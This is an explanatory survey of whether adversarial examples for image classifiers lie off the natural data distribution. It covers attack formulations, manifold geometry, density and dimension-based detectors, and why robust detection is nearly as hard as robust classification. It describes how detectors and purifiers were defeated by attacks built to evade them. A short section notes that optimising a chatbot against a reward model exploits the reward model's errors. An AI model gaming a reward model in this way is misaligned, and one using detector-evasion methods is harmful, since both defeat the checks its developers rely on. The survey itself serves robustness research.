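# Do adversarial examples lie off the natural data distribution?

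## What does it mean for an adversarial example to lie off the data distribution?

An adversarial example is an input, found by search, on which a trained model gives a wrong output that a competent human would not give. Image classifiers are the best-studied case. A classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "frog" or "truck", usually with a probability that serves as its confidence. In 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, showed that barely visible changes to an image could make the best classifiers of the time fail. Biggio and colleagues showed the same independently that year, according to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). Researchers have disagreed ever since about where such images lie. Some think they fall outside the distribution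 of natural images, where training never constrained the model. Others think many of them fall inside it and are ordinary errors that a search can find.

Take CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 3,072 numbers, and each number runs from 0 to 255. An attacker starts from a photograph of a frog that the classifier labels correctly and adds a perturbation, a list of 3,072 small changes. In the most commonly reported setting, which *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes, no value may move by more than 8 steps out of 255. A pixel value of 120 must end up between 112 and 128, and people still see the frog. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the attacker's problem is

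max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255,

where x is the photograph, y its correct label, f the classifier, and L the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The symbol ‖δ‖∞ is the max norm, the largest change to any single value. The usual attack computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, nudges every value in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats.

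Adversarial training is the main defence. The developer attacks the model during training and trains it on the resulting images with their original labels. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack within the size limit. The attack is usually AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that *RobustBench* (2020) adopted for its public ranking of models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that, after more than a decade of work on defences, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on that ranking at a size limit of 8/255 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly. The best model without adversarial training classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, about six points more.

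### The manifold picture

The data distribution is the probability distribution that natural inputs, including the training data, come from. For photographs, it assigns high density to images like those cameras produce and almost none to static made by choosing every pixel value at random. An input is off-distribution if it has zero or negligible density under the data distribution.

Most work on the question also assumes the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural inputs lie on or near a surface (the data manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) uses a set of 698 images of a sculpted face as a test case. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels, so the ambient dimension, the number of input coordinates, is 4,096. Only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number)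 varied between images, so the intrinsic dimension, the number of values needed to specify an image in the set, is three. The codimension is the difference, 4,093. When eight standard methods estimate the intrinsic dimension from the images alone, their results range from 3.49 to 25.71 for the faces, and from 7.92 to 84.66 for images of the handwritten digit 1, where the expected value is between 8 and 11.

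*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) reports that the number of samples a classifier needs depends strongly on the intrinsic dimension and only a little on the ambient dimension. A classifier can therefore do well on natural images after seeing very little of the space around them.

In the simplest picture, every natural input lies on a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The paper has two dimensions and the curve has one, since a single number is enough to locate a point along it. At each point, the tangent direction runs along the curve and the normal direction is at a right angle to it. A small step along the tangent ends very close to another natural input, but a step along the normal does not.

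For images, far more directions lead off the surface than along it, although a flat drawing makes the two look evenly matched. The face images have 3 tangent directions at each point and 4,093 normal ones. A perturbation in a random direction has on average 3/4,096 of its squared length along the surface, less than 0.1%, so nearly any change that ignores the surface leaves it almost at a right angle. *The Dimpled Manifold Model* calls the usual flat drawing "highly misleading" because the drawing shows the attacker pushing an image towards training images of another class.

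Researchers also apply this vocabulary to embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent an image internally. *GeoDetect* (2026), for example, splits the adversarial embeddings of vision-language models into tangent and normal components. The term "off-manifold" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies the space.

The claim also has to specify a scale. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) acknowledges that real images concentrate near a manifold rather than exactly on it, and calls the low dimension an empirical and conjectural premise. If the surface had no thickness, every altered image would lie off it, but so would an untouched photograph whose pixel values the camera had rounded to whole numbers, so the claim would be true without distinguishing the two. Sensor noise, however, gives the surface some thickness. A particle-physics paper, *A High-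 and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), illustrates the effect with noisy data along a curve in three-dimensional space. The data look one-dimensional from far away, but closer up the noise makes them look two- and then three-dimensional. For an attacked photograph, the useful question is whether 8/255 is a large or small distance compared with the variation that nature and cameras already produce.

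Images may also lie on more than one surface. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) summarises evidence from Brown and colleagues (2023) that images of different classes seem to lie on separate manifolds. Kindermans and Staats (2022) argue in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that the separation fails even for handwritten digits, since some people's 7 looks exactly like other people's 1.

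### Shift, location and cause

"Adversarial examples are off-distribution" can mean three different things, and much of the argument in the literature comes from switching between these meanings.

The shift claim is that attacked images, taken together, have a different distribution from natural images. This is nearly trivial, since error rates alone establish it, as Kindermans and Staats point out. If a model misclassifies one natural image in a hundred but most attacked ones, the two sets of images cannot have the same distribution. Detection experiments also support the claim. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark* reports that even simple detectors identify AutoAttack images at 8/255 almost perfectly, although other attacks with similar success rates are much harder to detect.

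The location claim is that a particular image, such as the attacked frog, lies where the data distribution has zero or negligible density. This does not follow from the shift claim. If someone keeps only the photographs that a classifier gets wrong from a large natural set, the classifier's error rate on them is 100%, so their distribution differs from that of the full set, yet every one is still a natural photograph. An attack could in principle work the same way, by steering towards rare but natural images. A detector that separates two collections therefore shows that they differ, but not that any given member lies outside the natural distribution.

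The cause claim is that the model errs on the attacked frog because the image lies off-distribution. Even a secure location claim would not establish this, as results from 2013 already showed. Szegedy and colleagues trained three small networks on halves of MNIST's 60,000 handwritten training digits, and the networks misread 2.0% to 2.1% of test digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised each network's error to 100%. Random noise of size 0.06 raised it only to between 2.2% and 2.6%, and noise of size 0.1 to between 2.6% and 2.8%. Noise speckles the background, which is blank in ordinary digits, so the noisy digits are off-distribution as surely as the adversarial ones. The networks still read nearly all the noisy digits correctly, even though those with noise of size 0.1 lie further from the originals than the adversarial digits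 do.

So leaving the distribution does not produce errors by itself, and the direction of departure matters a great deal. This is compatible with the claim that adversarial examples cause errors because they lie off the distribution. On this view, training determines the model's answers only on the surface. Its answers elsewhere are accidental but mostly right, and a search finds the wrong ones. If so, most of the errors should disappear once training covers the region around the surface. Kindermans and Staats tested this by adding noise to the training images of an artificial task, and most of the errors did disappear.

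### When an error counts as on-manifold

If some adversarial examples lie on the manifold, the cause claim cannot cover them. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give the definition that such a test needs. Let p(y | x̃) be the probability, under the data distribution, that an image x̃ has the label y. An on-manifold adversarial example for an image x with label y is a perturbed version x̃, itself on the manifold, such that

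f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

In words, the classifier no longer answers y, although y is still the most probable label.

The second condition, that the true label stays the same, is easy to overlook because the size limit on pixel attacks usually ensures it. Changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255 will not turn a frog into a truck. Moving along the manifold, however, can change the true label. One can gradually deform a handwritten 5 into a 6, passing only through shapes that somebody might have written, and a classifier that labels the result "6" is right. Without the condition on the label, even a perfect classifier would have on-manifold "adversarial examples" wherever such a path exists. Stutz and colleagues criticize a well-known theoretical argument by Tsipras and colleagues that robustness conflicts with accuracy, because the argument allows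 an attack to change the input's true label.

Off the manifold, the data distribution has no density and so does not determine p(y | x̃). It therefore provides no correct label to compare with the classifier's output. The correct label comes from people, who still see a 5 when they look at the speckled digit. Any claim that a model is wrong off-distribution depends on human perception, which is why the definition of an adversarial example refers to a human judge.

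### Nobody has the true distribution

All of these definitions refer to p, which nobody knows for natural images. Researchers have only a finite sample, such as MNIST's 60,000 training digits in a space of 784 dimensions. The edges of the distribution are especially hard to determine. Kindermans and Staats observe that different lenses corrupt images in different ways and that compression leaves artefacts, so it is hard to rule out that some camera would produce a given faint pattern. They add that attempts to build a new test set for ImageNet, the large standard collection of photographs, seem to have changed the distribution. The labels are uncertain too. For example, one ImageNet photograph shows both a dog and a pile of cherries.

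Every test of the location claim therefore replaces the natural distribution with a stand-in. One option is a generative model, a network that has learned to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image. Stutz and colleagues trained one for each class of handwritten characters, clothing and faces, and treated its possible outputs as the manifold. Using a separate model for each class also keeps the true label roughly fixed. But the models' outputs only approximate natural images, and Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their on-manifold examples are, strictly speaking, off the true manifold.

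A renderer avoids that problem. The one written for the same study draws the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates them. An image lies on the manifold if the renderer can draw it. Any other image's distance from the manifold is its distance to the nearest image the renderer can draw.

Kindermans and Staats went further with Squiggles, a synthetic dataset of 60 × 60 images of curves, each labeled by whether the curve crosses itself. A formula generates each curve and geometry software computes its label, so the experimenters can recompute the label after every change instead of assuming it stayed the same. They know the distribution completely, but it contains only images of curves. Stand-in datasets that allow a more exact answer tend to resemble photographs less, so any conclusion about photographs has to be inferred from them.

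### How the off-distribution view began

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples by using a standard optimiser to approximate the smallest change to an image that would give it a chosen wrong label. They succeeded on every image they tried. They were puzzled that a network could generalise well enough to do well on test sets and still have an error next to every test image.

They suggested that adversarial examples have "extremely low probability", so that a test set almost never contains one, and yet are dense, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers, so that one lies close to every image. They also called them low-probability "pockets". Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the analogy with a classifier that should recognise positive numbers but instead accepts positive irrationals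 and negative rationals. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability one, so the classifier passes any such test, even though it misclassifies every rational number and there are rationals arbitrarily close to every test case. Tanay and Griffin then asked why training would ever produce such a strange rule. The 2013 paper has no detailed answer beyond the high non-linearity of deep networks.

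Szegedy and colleagues' own data fit badly with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets. They made adversarial changes for a network trained on one half of MNIST, enlarged them to size 0.1, and tested the resulting digits on a network trained on the other half. The second network misread 43% of them, compared with 2.7% for digits with random noise of the same size. If each network's errors were scattered by accident, the two networks should not share so many.

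A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that the networks are too linear. Consider a linear model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum changes by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the change is about 0.96. If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical change is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. This difference explains why the 2013 result found random noise harmless but perturbations found by search harmful.

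Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same method to work. In a single step, they changed every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raised the loss. On MNIST, with a large step of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a maxout network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The errors also filled broad, continuous regions along the attack direction, which is direct evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets.

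"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" drops the claim that adversarial examples occupy small pockets, but still places them off the data distribution. It describes classifiers as a "Potemkin village" that works on natural data and fails at points of low probability, with correct answers only on a thin manifold around the data. However, its explanation of the errors hardly depends on the distribution. In a linear model, changing each input by ε can shift the output by ε·m·n, where m is the average weight magnitude and n is the number of inputs, whether or not the altered image is a natural one. The linear explanation is therefore compatible with adversarial examples lying off the distribution, but gives little support to the claim that this causes the errors. A control experiment also suggests that some knowledge of the distribution isn't enough to protect a model. An attack raised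 a generative model's error rate from 0.88% to 97.5%, even though the model had been trained to capture the distribution of digits as well as to classify them.

In 2018, Stutz and colleagues described the theory that adversarial examples leave the manifold as widely accepted. It is no longer widely accepted as a complete explanation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) lists it as one of several rival theories and argues that it cannot fully explain adversarial examples because they also exist on the manifold.

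### Reward models

The same question arises for reward models, where more depends on the answer. A reward model is trained on human preference judgements to score outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. This adjustment is a search over the reward model's inputs, and it favours answers that the reward model overrates as readily as good ones. No rule like 8/255 keeps the search close to a natural starting point, so the answers can end up far from anything the human judges compared. If the reward model's errors lie off-distribution, developers can limit the damage by keeping the chatbot's answers close to familiar ones or by flagging unusual answers. If many of the errors lie inside the distribution, neither precaution will stop the search from exploiting them, because the answers need not be unusual.

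## Can measurements tell adversarial images from natural ones?

In 2017 and 2018, several research groups looked for direct evidence that adversarial images lie off the data distribution. Each group calculated a score for natural and adversarial images and showed that the two sets score differently, in some cases by a large margin. These differences support the claim only if the score tracks distance from natural images. Several of the scores seem to track something else, such as the traces that a particular attack leaves.

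### Likelihood under a generative model

The most direct approach is to estimate the density of the data distribution at each image. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed that adversarial examples lie mostly in low-probability regions of the training distribution and fool classifiers mainly for that reason. They compared this to training a classifier on handwritten digits and testing it on photographs of house numbers.

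To estimate the density they trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that goes through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from the values before it. Multiplying the predictions gives a probability for the whole image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x₃₀₇₂ | x₁, …, x₃₀₇₁).

The model was trained only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, with no information about the attacks or the classifier. Its score for an image is in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) divided by 3,072, so a higher score means a less likely image. CIFAR-10 test images average 3.0.

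Song and colleagues used this score to test single images by ranking each one against the training images. If T of the N training images are no more likely than the new image, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if only 49 of them are no more likely than the new image, its p-value is 50/50,001, or about 0.001. For images from the training distribution, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of unaltered test images nearly were. The p-values of images attacked at 8/255 were clearly uneven, most of all for the single-step attack and its repeated version, and less so for two attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

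This is evidence about individual images, unlike a comparison of error rates, but a control in the same paper weakens the link to the classifier's errors. Song and colleagues added a random whole number between −8 and 8 to every colour value of the 10,000 test images. Of the noisy images, 9,874 scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 175 of the unaltered ones. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a rise from 3.0 to 4.5 makes it 2 to the power 4,608 times less likely, because tiny irregularities in every pixel add up. The classifier still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% of the unaltered ones.

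Song and colleagues answered that robustness to noise comes from the network's design, and that the data do not guarantee it. To show this, they defined a second classifier that copies the first on images below 4.5 bits per dimension and guesses at random above that. It would score about 90.6% on unaltered test images and 11.0% on noisy ones. The two classifiers would perform almost identically in ordinary testing, which supports the idea that a classifier's answers off the distribution are accidental. But as with the noisy digits of 2013, leaving the distribution was not enough to make the original network fail.

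Likelihood is also an unreliable guide to what looks natural. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that generative models trained on CIFAR-10, including PixelCNNs, give photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own test images. Song and colleagues had already noticed that their PixelCNN detected changes that lower an image's probability much more easily than changes that raise it. So a low likelihood is some evidence that an image has left the distribution, but images with a high likelihood may have left it too.

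### Moving an image back

If an image fools the classifier because it lies off the distribution, moving it back should correct the error. Song and colleagues built a purifier based on this idea. It goes through the image's colour values in the order the PixelCNN predicts them and replaces each with the most probable value within 16 steps of the original. The result only approximates the most probable image in that range, because an exact search would take too long.

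Under the strongest attack tested at 8/255, the purifier raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 46%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92% to 85%. Adversarial training alone reached 32% at best, but it reached 70% when combined with a variant of the purifier that left sufficiently likely images unchanged. These attacks targeted only the classifier, not the purifier. Song and colleagues also attacked the two together, but the 100 images they generated in ten hours of computing failed to fool the system. They argued that changes that make an image more probable have little to do with changes that cause errors, so a change should rarely do both.

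In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke this defence, reducing its accuracy under attack from 46% to 9% with practically the same limit on perturbation size. They also found that adding the purifier to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

The classifier thus still made errors after the purifier had moved the images towards higher likelihood. The purifier may not have moved them far enough, since Song and colleagues had found that purified images remained less likely than unaltered ones. Or the classifier may err on images to which the PixelCNN assigns high likelihood. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the large gains that seemed to support the causal claim depended on attacks that did not account for the purifier.

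Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images in small steps. The purifier adds random noise to an image and then runs the model to remove it. The premise is that denoising returns the image to the data manifold. Higher accuracy would not confirm this by itself, because enough random noise can mask the attacker's pattern whether the attacked image was on or off the manifold. The denoiser may then only make the noisy image clear enough to classify. As with the PixelCNN, the informative measurement is accuracy under attacks on the purifier and classifier together.

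### Comparing batches

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, compared whole sets of inputs. Their test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a family of smooth functions that each assign a number to an image. For two sets of images A and B,

MMD = max over f of (average of f on A − average of f on B).

If both sets come from the same distribution, every function in the family should have similar averages on them. The researchers resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how large a gap chance alone produces, and tested the hypothesis of a common distribution at the 5% significance level. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size only if all 200 repetitions of the test rejected that hypothesis.

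The table gives their results for MNIST digits. The saliency-map attack changes a small number of influential pixels. The last two attacks target simpler classifiers: a support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries, and a decision tree, which checks one pixel after another. The discrepancies are averages over sets of 1,000 digits.

| Change to the digits | MMD from the training digits | Batch size for confident detection |
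|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | |
| Single-step attack, size 0.275 | 0.603 | 50 |
| Saliency-map attack, about 20 pixels | 0.14 | 100 |
| Support vector machine attack, size 0.25 | 0.524 | 10 |
| Decision tree attack, about 1 pixel | 0.1 | not detected at 500 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 | |
| Blurring | 1.021 | |

On Android malware and on medical data from blood serum, batches of 10 to 50 were enough to detect every attack that worked. On MNIST, the statistic mostly reflects how much of the image has changed. Blurring the digits changes it more than any of the attacks do, and the one-pixel attack has no measurable effect on it, even though that attack fools the decision tree.

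A batch test also provides evidence only about the shift claim, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot pick out individual adversarial inputs. Their formal argument, a version of the one from error rates, is limited to the shift claim too. They even place an adversarially altered image of a 5 inside the real distribution of 5s, because it is still a 5. Song and colleagues nevertheless cited them as having made the same discovery.

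Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reported that the test failed on the photographs of CIFAR-10. It missed images from their own attack even with a batch of 10,000, the entire test set. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, traced such failures to the way researchers had applied the test. They replaced its fixed family of functions with one that a neural network learns, tuned the test's power to detect differences, and corrected for dependence among the attacked images. The improved test did distinguish natural from adversarial data. This result supports the shift claim but is not evidence for or against the location claim.

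Grosse and colleagues also tried to detect single inputs by training the network with an extra output for adversarial digits. When training included the attack being tested, the network flagged at least 99.78% of single-step digits and about 84% of saliency-map digits, while wrongly flagging 0.5% of natural ones. When the only adversarial digits in training were single-step ones, it flagged just 9.63% of saliency-map digits and misclassified the rest. Training on the saliency-map attack, however, let it flag 96.6% of single-step digits with perturbations of size 0.275. If the network had learned to recognise departure from the natural distribution in general, detection should have transferred in both directions. It seems instead to have learned, at least in part, the marks of the attacks in its training set.

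### Density and dimension inside the network

Other detectors use the network's internal activations, where classes differ in simpler ways than they do in pixels. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that adversarial images lie off the data manifold and asked how a detector could exploit this. For example, an attacked image of a frog might be labeled "truck". If the image lies far from all real trucks, the low density of training trucks around it reveals the attack. If it lies close to real trucks and also close to the boundary where the network's answer changes, density helps little, but the network should be uncertain. The hardest case is an image near real trucks and far from the boundary, where both signals can fail.

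For density they used the last hidden layer. If φ(x) is the list of activations there, the score of an image x with predicted label t is

K(x) = sum, over training images xᵢ with label t, of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖²/σ²),

where σ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. For uncertainty they ran the network 50 times, each time with a random selection of units switched off, and measured how much the answers varied. A simple classifier then combined the two scores.

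The results are given as AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random unattacked one, so guessing would score 50%. The combined detector scored 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on a set of photographed house numbers. Its lowest score was 72.2%, on the single-step attack on CIFAR-10.

The comparison set included images with random noise of the same size as the attacks. This makes the detector's success more impressive, but it is weaker evidence that adversarial images lie off the manifold, because noisy images are off the manifold too. The detector must be using some other difference to separate them from adversarial images. The activations also come from the network that the attack fooled, so unusual values may only show that the attack disturbed the network. Finally, the detector's natural training images were ones the network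 had classified correctly, so the detector could not learn to distinguish unnatural images from natural ones that the network gets wrong.

The uncertainty signal reverses depending on the attack's settings. When an iterated attack on CIFAR-10 stopped as soon as the label changed, 83.4% of the attacked images made the network more uncertain than the originals had. Only 4.0% did when the same attack continued well past that point. Density fell for 98.8% of the images in the longer attack, which is why the detector that combines both signals still worked.

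Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that density can miss what matters. In a two-dimensional illustration, a normal and an adversarial point each have 50 neighbours within the same distance, and identical kernel densities. The neighbours differ only in how they are arranged. Local intrinsic dimension (LID) captures the arrangement by measuring how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a line, doubling the radius doubles the count, and on a flat sheet it quadruples the count, so the dimension is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. With distances r₁ to r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

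LID = −1 / [average of ln(rᵢ / r_k)].

If a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is about 1.7. If they are at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the estimate is about 12.5, because the number of neighbours rises from zero to four over a short range of distances. In the illustration, the estimate is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

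Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to have higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because an attack can change every pixel and so use all the dimensions of the space. They also expected an attacked image to have neighbours from more than one class surface, which together span more dimensions than one surface does alone. They estimated LID at each layer of the network, using as few as 20 neighbours from a random batch of 100 images. Attacked images had significantly higher LID, and the difference grew in deeper layers. A detector based on these scores generally beat earlier detectors across five attacks and three datasets. They presented this as a proof of concept and ran the attacks at default settings.

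Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, then found that LID is ineffective when the attacker makes the images on a different network. This result fits better with LID measuring how an attack distorts one network's activations than with LID measuring how far an image is from natural photographs, since that distance does not depend on which network the attacker used. Neither density nor LID directly measures distance to the data manifold, which Stutz and colleagues could measure for characters from their renderer.

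### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that ten published detectors, including those of Grosse et al. and Feinman et al., failed against attacks designed to evade them. Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) gave a general reason to expect such failures.

In his setting, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a photograph x of a frog, up to distance ε, if it labels x itself "frog" and either rejects every other image within ε or labels it "frog" as well. From any such detector one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2:

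1. The attacker moves the frog x by at most ε/2, which gives an image x̂.
2. The classifier runs the detector on x̂. If the detector returns a label, the classifier returns the same one. That label must be "frog", since x̂ is within ε of x.
3. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns its label.
4. The search cannot come up empty, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.
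5. Whichever image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector accepts it, so its label must again be "frog".

The new classifier is therefore wrong at ε/2 only on photographs where the detector already fails at ε. This closely parallels coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half that number.

Tramèr used the result to check whether claims about detectors were plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best result at the time, without extra training data, was about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, though none of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough.

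The classifier constructed in the proof cannot be run in practice, because searching every image within ε/2 for one that a deep network accepts is intractable. In principle, a practical robust detector could therefore exist without a practical robust classifier. Tramèr considered this unlikely to explain the published claims. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, data rather than computing power seemed to limit robustness, and nobody knew how to gain robustness through slower computation. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees also fit the theorem well. One such detector on CIFAR-10 came within 3% of the error that the theorem predicts from the best classifier of the same kind.

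These results limit how useful "off-distribution" is as a test for adversarial images. Suppose every adversarial image within 8/255 of a photograph lay off the natural distribution, and a program could reliably recognise this while passing natural images. Rejecting the images it flagged would give a robust detector at 8/255 and so, ignoring computing time, a robust classifier at 4/255. Writing the program would therefore be about as hard as robust classification, which adversarial training has only partly solved. Adversarial images could still all lie off the natural distribution, but nobody can yet check this on images chosen to pass the check. Near-perfect detection of AutoAttack images doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers every image within the limit and AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors.

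Successful detection would not establish that adversarial images lie off the data distribution either. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects an input if any image within ε/2 of it would receive a different label. To be accepted, an adversarial image of a frog would need the same wrong label everywhere within ε/2, including at a point halfway back to the original, where the robust classifier still outputs "frog". The detector does not use the data distribution. It also rejects some natural images, so its accuracy on them can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

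### Detectors in 2026

Researchers still build detectors on the idea of deviation from a reference distribution. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, apply one method to adversarial images, machine-written text, hallucinations and watermarks. They take a model's internal representation z of an input and compute its Mahalanobis distance from a set of reference examples,

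d = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the average of the reference examples and Σ describes how they vary. Dividing by Σ makes a step count for more in directions where the reference examples hardly differ. The user decides what the reference is: unaltered images for one task, human writing or factual statements for another. A false statement can be perfectly ordinary English and still lie far from a reference set of true ones, so a large distance shows a difference from the chosen collection, which need not be a departure from natural inputs.

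*GeoDetect* makes a stronger claim about vision-language models, which place images and captions in a shared embedding space. It argues theoretically that attacks push embeddings off the manifold of clean ones. Clean embeddings vary widely in a few directions and very little in most others. The argument models clean and adversarial embeddings as Gaussian and assumes that the attacker tries to make the adversarial distribution as different as possible from the clean one. The best attack then multiplies each component of an embedding by λ/(σ + λ), where σ is the clean variance in that direction and λ is a constant. This shrinks a component to a tenth of its size where σ = 9λ, but keeps 99% of it where σ = 0.01λ. The resulting embedding lies mostly in directions where clean embeddings vary little.

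Measurements on CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, agree with the prediction. But a real attacker wants a wrong answer and gains nothing from being statistically conspicuous, so part of the conclusion comes from how the theory models the attacker. A further theorem, that adversarial embeddings are on average further from random clean embeddings than clean ones are, assumes that adversarial embeddings are already more than three times as far from the manifold as clean embeddings can be.

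The detector scores embeddings by nearest-neighbour distance, LID, Mahalanobis distance or kernel density. For one version of CLIP, under attacks at 8/255, all four scores reached an AUC of 100% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and between 96.6% and 99.7% on ImageNet. Detection can fail for models that fuse image and text in a further network, when the attack targets the fused representation. The AUC for nearest-neighbour distance fell to 51.9% for ALBEF on ImageNet, which is close to chance, and to 32.9% for TCL on an image-search task, where attacked images usually lay closer to clean ones than untouched images did. These attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

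Attacks that took the detector into account lowered most of the scores further. On image search with the Flickr30k photographs, nearest-neighbour AUC dropped from 100% to 61.2% for another version of CLIP and from 99.8% to 51.4% for ALBEF. LID did better on the COCO photographs, with AUCs of 83.8% to 94.7%, but its AUCs on Flickr30k ranged from 31.6% to 91.8%. *GeoDetect* describes the method as robust under these attacks, which fits the LID results on COCO but not the nearest-neighbour results. If attacks had to push embeddings far from clean ones, an attacker who knew the score could not have brought the AUC close to chance. Much of the measured distance therefore seems to arise because the other attacks were not designed to avoid it.

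## Why would a network fail just outside the data it was trained on?

Adding random noise to a photograph also takes it off the data distribution, but usually doesn't change a network's answer. The off-distribution view therefore has to explain why a network gives wrong answers in certain directions near almost every natural image, close enough for a search to find them. Most geometric accounts start from the fact that training corrects a model's weights only in directions that the training data span.

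### A classifier with 999 unused inputs

Suppose every input has 1,000 coordinates. The first coordinate, x₁, is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the remaining 999 are always zero. A linear classifier computes the score

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

and chooses the first class if the score is positive. Gradient descent, the standard training method, works out how the loss responds to each weight and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The response to weight wⱼ is proportional to xⱼ, because the weight affects the score only through the product wⱼxⱼ. Beyond the first coordinate, xⱼ is zero in every training example, so the other 999 weights never move. They keep the random values they had before training.

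Let those values have a standard deviation of 0.1, and let training bring w₁ to 2. The scores are then +2 and −2, and the classifier makes no errors on any amount of test data. The whole weight vector has length √(2² + 999 × 0.1²) ≈ 3.74. The shortest change that brings a score of 2 down to zero runs directly against the weight vector, and its length is

f(x) / ‖w‖ = 2 / 3.74 ≈ 0.53.

Anything slightly longer flips the answer. If the attacker can instead change every coordinate by up to ε, they can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 81.7, including 79.7 from the unused inputs, so ε = 2/81.7 ≈ 0.0245 is enough. An attacker who stays on the line that contains the data must move x₁ from 1 to 0, a distance of 1.0. A random change of length 0.53 typically shifts the score by only 0.06, so noise has little effect.

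More data of the same kind would not help, because the other coordinates would still be zero. Weight decay does help, because it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step, and the training examples push only w₁ back up. The table assumes that decay removes 0.1% of each weight per step and that w₁ stays at 2.

| Steps of weight decay | Typical size of an unused weight | Shortest change that reaches the boundary | Same, as a limit per coordinate |
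|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.0245 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.86 | 0.064 |
| 3,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

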